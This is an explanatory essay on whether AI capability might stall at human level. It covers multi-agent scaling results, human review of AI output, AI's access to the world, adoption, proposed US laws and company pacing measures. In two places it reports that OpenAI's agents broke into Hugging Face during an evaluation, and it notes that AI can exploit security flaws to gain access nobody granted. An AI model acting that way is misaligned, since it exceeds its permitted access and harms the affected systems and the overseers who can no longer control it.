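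Human groups also benefit from specialisation, since a chemist and a lawyer know different things. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much near-identical copies can gain from specialising, because the specialists in today's AI groups are often one general model with different instructions. A developer could train real specialists and copy those. Mixing models doesn't seem to be enough. When Kim and colleagues combined stronger and weaker models on a web-search test, groups with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up only of the stronger model, while groups without a coordinator gained 2 points.

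### Many attempts or one line of thought

Even copies that never communicate with each other can achieve a lot if there is a way to recognise a correct answer. Suppose a system finds a certain proof once in 1,000 attempts. If 5,000 copies each try once, there is a 99% chance that at least one finds it, and a proof checker can pick it out. If the copies are instead asked which economic policy is best for the next thirty years, one of them may give the right answer, but nobody can tell which one.

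Repetition also has diminishing returns when the attempts receive a score instead of a pass or a fail. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, describe the expected best score of N independent attempts as roughly

μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

where μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Calculated exactly, the best of 100 attempts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Each hundredfold increase in the number of copies therefore adds only a little over one standard deviation.

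Other problems need a line of thought in which each step builds on the one before. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compares this approach with separate attempts in competitive programming. At every level of computation, a model that repeatedly checked and revised its own solution did better than separate attempts, which mainly saved time. But revision eventually stopped helping, and the best results came from running several lines of revision side by side.

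If a problem has parts that a computer can check, agents working as a group can build on each other's progress instead of only making repeated attempts. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs along with proofs that they work. It divides each proof into smaller goals and shares progress between the agents working on them. Giving more computation to one such group remained worthwhile up to about 1,200 calls to the model, while an agent working alone did better to start a fresh attempt after about 22 calls.

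### Groups against single agents on equal budgets

Many experiments that seem to show the benefit of groups give the group far more computation than the single system. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with results from Choi and colleagues (2025), who tested a debate among five agents. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and the debate reached 71.5%. But a simple vote among five separate answers, with no debate, reached 74.7%, so the gain came from having five answers, and adding discussion made the result worse than voting alone.

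Across nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that groups of agents scored on average 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents that could answer repeatedly or had a matching budget. Groups beat one answer from a single agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the lead disappeared once the single agent could answer several times.

Results are less clear on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, debate scored 1.5 points lower than voting with the same number of tokens. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate scored 1.3 points higher at a similar budget, and that a method in which models build on each other's answers scored 2.7 points higher. Differences this small probably depend on the model and the setup.

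*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of group on questions that require combining several facts, giving each the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and a pair of debaters 38.0%. The single agent matched or beat the groups at every token budget except the smallest, which was too small for any real reasoning.

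Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. A message that one agent sends to another can't contain more information about the answer than the notes it was written from, and it usually leaves something out. This gives a single agent an advantage only if it can make full use of all the notes. They expect groups to become competitive when the material is too long or too noisy for that. Designing an aircraft, for example, involves far more material than one engineer can keep in mind, so people form organisations to do it.

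Kim and colleagues covered more practical work. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation, with roughly equal computation for groups and single agents. The models dated from 2025 and included GPT-5, and most groups were small. The table gives the change in success rate relative to a single agent, for the best and worst of four ways of organising a group:

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
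|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study the news, another the company's official filings and another its operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. Making an object in Minecraft, however, means looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object, in that order, and the groups still divided this among several agents. One looked up a recipe that took no time to find, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the last agent did necessary work.

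The average change was −0.3%, but individual results ranged so widely, from −70% to +81%, that the average is not very informative. Kim and colleagues also found that groups rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule is rough, since one kind of group did improve on the office tasks. Groups could also remain useful as models improve, because people can give better models harder tasks.

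The best results for groups come from Wang and colleagues, who tested agents on twelve long, automatically scored tasks, such as speeding up code for AI chips and writing a computer-checked proof. Each agent ran a fairly small model and worked for up to 12 hours. On ten of the twelve tasks, ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 agents working alone. On the proof task, the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. Team members shared their discoveries on a message board and had no manager, and adding a manager made the teams perform worse.

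A single team of 100 agents did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested it, and on two of them it also did worse than the best of 100 lone agents. Scores fell on all four tasks as the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. On a machine-learning task, doubling one agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while a second agent working alongside it for 6 hours added 5.4 points.

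The evidence therefore shows most clearly that groups help with work that divides naturally or has a reliable test, and it suggests organising them as many small teams. However, none of the experiments ran thousands of agents on one project for a year, so we can learn little from them about the groups Genewein and colleagues describe.

### A thousand average researchers and one exceptional one

Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford, and the same doubt applies to many human-level systems working together. If "human-level" means average, a million copies might write many competent papers without ever producing an idea that changes the field.

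There is some evidence that adding more workers does not always make up for a gap in ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that in some fields, exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers, judging mainly by citations. It also describes a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov won against tens of thousands of people, who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players.

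Both examples are weaker evidence than they look. Citations exaggerate differences between researchers, because the person who publishes first gets most of the credit even if someone else would have found the same result a month later. In the chess game, the World team lasted 62 moves against Kasparov, which very few of the voters could have done alone. Voting on each move also makes it hard to follow a plan, so a better-organised team might have done better.

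Wang and colleagues tested quantity against quality more directly by comparing teams running the small model with agents running a leading one, GPT-5.6-sol, at equal cost. The small model's teams won on four of eight tasks. On the proof task, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one team of ten, but eight teams, for the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, scored 52.0 to the agents' 47.9. On these tasks, where a computer could pick out the best attempt, quantity made up for lower quality about half the time.

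Many human-level systems working together may still struggle to find rare ideas. If an idea is five standard deviations better than a system's average, the system produces one that good about once in 3.5 million attempts. A large enough group would find one, provided someone recognised it among millions of worse ideas. If the system can't produce the idea at all, extra copies don't help. The copies would also have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments.

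The objection is strong if AI systems stop at the level of an ordinary adult and weak if they stop at the level of the best human alive. A company can hire only one Radford, but if an AI system became as good as he is, its developer could run a thousand copies of it and wouldn't need any average ones.

### Whether a cap on each system would cap AI as a whole

Human history suggests that AI capabilities would keep growing even if each system stayed at human level. The human brain has changed little in tens of thousands of years, but people have gone from stone tools to spacecraft. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the recent growth in human abilities to people leaving behind knowledge and tools that others can use, and dividing labour so that some can specialise. They point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm for his food,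 even with all the right books.

AI groups could use both processes, probably faster than people do. When one copy proves a useful theorem or writes a good program, every other copy can use it the same day. The group's knowledge could grow far beyond what any person or organisation has today, even if no copy were cleverer than a person. Work that depends on slow experiments would still have to wait for them.

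A cap on individual systems would still limit what a group of them could do. A million copies of an average club player would probably lose to a modern chess engine, however they organised themselves, because none of them could evaluate positions as well as the engine does. There may be similar problems in science or politics, where finding or even recognising a good answer requires one mind to understand more at once than any human can. AI would stay near the level of the best human organisations on those problems, but it could go well past them on work that a group can divide or check.

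## Access to the world and deliberate limits

A group of AI systems might be able to run an airline better than any board of directors, but it won't run one unless somebody gives it access to the bank accounts and the authority to sign contracts. Such access is called a system's affordances, while its capability is what it could do with the right access. People control most of that access, so what AI does in practice could stay near the human level even if its abilities kept growing.

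### Intelligence and power

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend less on intelligence than on power, the ability to change one's environment. People gained most of that power through better knowledge and tools, not better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who work with it.

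Intelligence and power are different. A model that can only answer questions is as intelligent as the same model with the passwords to a power grid, but only the second can cause a blackout. But power partly follows from intelligence. People give more responsibility to whoever does good work, and a system that is good at finding security flaws can use them to gain access that nobody gave it. The AI Futures Project expects that a company with superintelligent AI could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape.

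Treating an AI's power as its owner's also assumes that the owner controls the AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they changed their environment a good deal, but nobody at OpenAI gained any power from this.

### Whether people still improve the result

The assisted baseline rises with AI, so it can't reveal a ceiling. It can reveal whether people still help, if researchers also test the AI alone with the same time and computing power:

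human contribution = team's result − AI's result alone

If people contribute nothing, the team does only as well as the AI alone, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim still holds. If their contribution is negative, the AI does better without them, at least until they learn not to interfere.

As an AI improves, human review can start to make its results worse, even if the reviewers are as skilled as before. Suppose a doctor reviews an AI's diagnoses, corrects half of its mistakes, and wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers. If the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the doctor corrects 50 mistakes and wrongly overrules 9 correct answers, so together they get 941 right. If the AI is right in 990 cases, the same doctor corrects 5 and wrongly overrules about 10, so together they get about 985 right, fewer than the AI alone. In this example, the doctor's review lowers accuracy once the AI is right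 more than about 98% of the time.

In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament in which players could use any help they liked, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Knowing when to trust which program mattered more than being a great player. Engines have since improved so much that people have very little left to correct. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, nearly every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw. This could mean that the players add nothing, or that play is so close to perfect that nobody can add anything. Organisers could test which is true by starting games from positions that slightly favour one side and seeing whether players with engines score better than the same engines alone.

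Studies outside chess have found similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, teams of humans and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together helped when the people were better than the AI, but hurt when the AI was better. Teams did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, also from 2024, doctors scored 76% on difficult diagnoses with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. The doctors had little training in using it and often kept to their first opinion. These experiments used models that are now very old, and people should find even less to correct in better ones.

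In mathematics, nobody has compared Alpöge and Claude's work on the Riemann proof with what Claude could do alone from the same starting point. For most of OpenAI's October results, a person had little to contribute beyond choosing the problem.

That last contribution may outlast the others. A couple planning a wedding have to tell the planner what they want, however good the planner is. Similarly, people could remain essential to deciding what AI should do long after they stopped improving how it does it, and this would not limit AI's abilities.

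Forecasters of AI research use an easier comparison. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. People could still add something to the automated team at that point. All of the forecasters expect the milestone in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

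### What AI systems can reach

Genewein and colleagues do not forecast AI's connections to the world or the laws that govern them, though they acknowledge that both will matter greatly, along with computing power. These connections are growing at very different rates.

AI systems have their widest access in software. Companies let AI agents read and rewrite entire programs, and Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated about 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Companies tend to widen this access because an agent that can't open the files is of little use. A system can also gain access that its owners don't permit. Genewein and colleagues report that AI found and checked nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, each of which could let an ordinary user take control of the machine. The AI also drafted repairs,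 so the same skill can be used to prevent unauthorized access.

Access to money is more restricted. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced ways for AI agents to make purchases, but the agents spend their owners' money within limits the owners set. That year, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, which lost money partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost. That result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and owners will probably raise the limits for systems that make a profit. Money is the easiest affordance to turn into the others, since it can buy computing time, laboratory work and people's labour.

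AI has almost no legal standing, and this is not clearly changing. An AI system can't own property or be a party to a contract in its own name. A US appeals court ruled in 2025 that only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work, and Utah has passed a law against recognising AI as a legal person. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that software could control an American company that has no human members, though other lawyers dispute this. A simpler route is for a system to act through a person who signs what it writes, so its lack of legal standing limits it only if that person reads the document before signing.

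Access to laboratories is growing more slowly. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the system planned and carried out some well-known chemical reactions. Some commercial laboratories take orders over the internet, so an AI system with a budget doesn't need its own. But somebody has to build and staff each laboratory, and there are good reasons to keep some closed to AI, such as the risk that someone will use an AI system to make a dangerous virus.

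Robots are the scarcest of all. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. That is about one for every 1,700 people. At 9% growth a year, reaching one robot for every ten people would take about 60 years. At 50%, it would take 13. A developer can copy a program in seconds, but the number of robots grows much more slowly, so AI may depend for a long time on people to carry out its instructions in the physical world.

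One reason affordances might settle near the human level is that employers design their accounts, spending limits and approval rules for people, so the simplest way to employ an AI agent is to give it the access of an employee in the same job. But this limits each agent separately. Ten thousand agents with a junior employee's access could together read every file that employee can see in one afternoon, which no person could do.

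### Slow adopters and eager ones

Cowen gives several reasons why organisations will be slow to use AI. One is cost disease, the tendency of the least productive parts of an economy to become a larger share of it. Suppose half of all spending goes on things that AI can make ten times cheaper and half on schools, courts and hospitals that don't change. If people keep buying the two in the same proportions, schools, courts and hospitals will grow to 91% of the economy. Cowen thinks many of these institutions will not use AI effectively for a long time, and gives university faculty senates as an example.

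Cowen also cites the O-ring model, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. According to the model, the weakest part of some kinds of work determines the quality of the whole. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right, and AI does nine of them with 99.9% reliability while a person does the tenth with 90%. The job succeeds 89.2% of the time. Making the AI ten times more reliable raises this only to 89.9%, because the person still fails 10% of the time. Cowen adds that people are not smart enough to notice directly how much better a new model is. If he is right, users could believe that AI had stopped improving when it was still getting better but their ability to benefit from it was not.

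But the same arithmetic is a strong argument for removing the person. If AI did each of the ten steps with 99.9% reliability, the job would succeed 99% of the time. The O-ring model predicts slow gains only where the person has to stay because the law requires it, the customer wants it or AI can't do one of the tasks.

Cowen's last reason is that new technologies have usually spread more slowly than sophisticated observers expected. Electricity arguably took up to forty years, though he thinks AI will be faster. Narayanan and Kapoor found slow adoption in AI too. They reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and most still relied on statistical methods that are decades old. Safety is one reason for the slow adoption. A tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's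 tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

The AI Futures Project replies that these are the most cautious users, and that the most eager ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study it cites, 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

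Figures like these count anyone who uses AI at all. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference note that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Both sets of figures date from 2024 and 2025, so they are better evidence of how AI use spreads than of how common it is now.

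Eager adopters matter most to whether AI capabilities stop near the human range, because AI companies are among them. These companies have few regulators to satisfy and know how to use their own models. A university that refuses to use AI will slow its own work, but the feedback loop in AI research doesn't depend on the university. Slow adoption elsewhere could therefore keep AI's effect on the economy modest for years while AI systems go far beyond the human range.

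### Limits set by law

Only a law could deliberately set a ceiling at the human level. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its right to exist.

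The word "match" puts this hard cap lower than the bill's name suggests, because the bill would ban systems at the human level as well as those above it. The summary does not specify which humans a system must match, and human ability varies widely. If matching an ordinary adult is enough, the ban may already cover some existing models. If a system has to match the best expert in every field, developers could build systems far more capable than most people before the ban applied.

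*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over in January 2027, but President Trump would still have to sign the bill, and he had resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

The SAFE AI Act would limit speed instead. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of it in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft, a federal body called CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing new models. It could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) conclude that this would in effect allow CAISI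 to ban fully automated AI research.

A speed limit slows progress without capping it. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, METR's time horizon would double five times in 18 months. If the law allowed only one doubling a year, those five doublings would take five years.

The draft is not yet a formal bill, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is delay. The government could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks AI can handle keeps doubling at the current rate, the systems CAISI had to regulate by then could handle tasks 32 times as long as today's systems can.

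### Delays that companies choose

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions) and its security against theft, and he said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

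The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the model behind this estimate probably underestimates the effect slightly. The effect is much smaller than the delay because Anthropic's other research continues. The company can keep looking for better methods in December and use them when the training run starts.

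Amodei has also promised a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. He would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, and Lifland calculated it for two earlier milestones:

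| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
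| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The wait applies to each new model, so the delays add up. But each wait delays progress by less than its full length because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's.

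None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei had earlier argued could greatly reduce the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. On a more favourable reading, the wait lets Anthropic practise a method that could later be extended, which Lifland also considers useful. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that an earlier change of pace at Anthropic was a good first step, but the industry needs slowdowns that outsiders can predict and verify.

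### Keeping models inside the company

A company can also finish a powerful model and use it only internally. This keeps the model away from criminals and gives the company time to study it. The public already learns about some abilities before getting access to them. For example, OpenAI had not released the model that produced its October mathematics results.

The main objection to keeping a model internal is that the company can still use it for its own research, where a better model can do most to speed up AI progress, and outsiders will find this use harder to see. Keeping a model internal doesn't guarantee containment either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation and weren't serving customers. The SAFE AI Act would therefore have government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. Amodei (2026) makes a similar proposal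 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, under which the government could block internal training and use that posed an unacceptable risk.

If companies kept their best models to themselves, AI would seem to stop improving to anyone who judged it by the products on sale. This apparent plateau could occur at any level, including the human level, while the unreleased models kept improving.

### What an enforced cap would have to measure

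A legal cap needs a quantity that an inspector can check. Capability is the most direct choice, since that is what people fear, but test scores depend on how someone runs the test. A legal limit of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have allowed GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard software and banned it with software adapted to the model. A company near the limit would also have a reason to make its model look weaker than it is. Lifland expects officials who block models for being too dangerous to have to make contested judgments, because the science of assessing the risks is still poor.

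Training computation is easier to count, but a worse guide to ability than it used to be. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws around the world largely assume that capabilities come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before answering. A model trained with less computation than the limit could exceed the intended level of ability by reasoning for longer. Better algorithms also weaken a fixed limit. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations now will need about 4 × 10²² in five years.

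SB 27, a California bill introduced on December 7, 2026, would limit the share of a company's computing power that can go to AI research and development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that this share includes training, experiments and running AI agents, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by moving work from one to another. The bill would also make companies wait before using a new model to automate research. Both rules would apply from April 2027 to developers that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3 model passed the second threshold in 2024, so in practice the spending threshold would decide who has to comply. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of the groups behind it.

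Limiting the share of computing power a company can use for research would not keep the amount constant. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company restricted to half of its computing power would have ten times as much for research after a year. To keep the amount constant, the government would have to cut the share to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two. Slower research would slow gains in efficiency, so the real cuts could be smaller, but the government would have to keep making them. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *RTFB* that the bill could also lead to speed limits and even absolute limits on capabilities, set by the government. An absolute limit would be a hard cap for the companies it covered.

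### Who would have to comply

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A cap that applied only in the United States would therefore limit the world's best AI for about a year at most, unless China also slowed down. This is one of his reasons for calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and that stopping would deprive people of its benefits, including treatments for disease.

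Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap. He doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, so he thinks a slowdown must outlast the American lead, which requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed. The AI Futures Project has published a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by making companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), even this plan assumes that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

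An agreement would need a way to catch cheats. Anthropic has suggested arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Inspectors can count missiles, and they can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. But if training becomes three times as efficient every year, a training run that needs the 946 megawatts of Colossus 2 today will need about 4 megawatts in five years, which would be far easier to hide. Governments would have to watch ever smaller computers to keep AI below a fixed level permanently, and critics reasonably worry about what else governments might do with that power.

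A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing, whether by law or by choice, would delay by at least a year the arrival of AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work. Oscar, who reports the forecast in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, calculates that all the possible delays, taken together, move the median arrival date back by seven to nine months.
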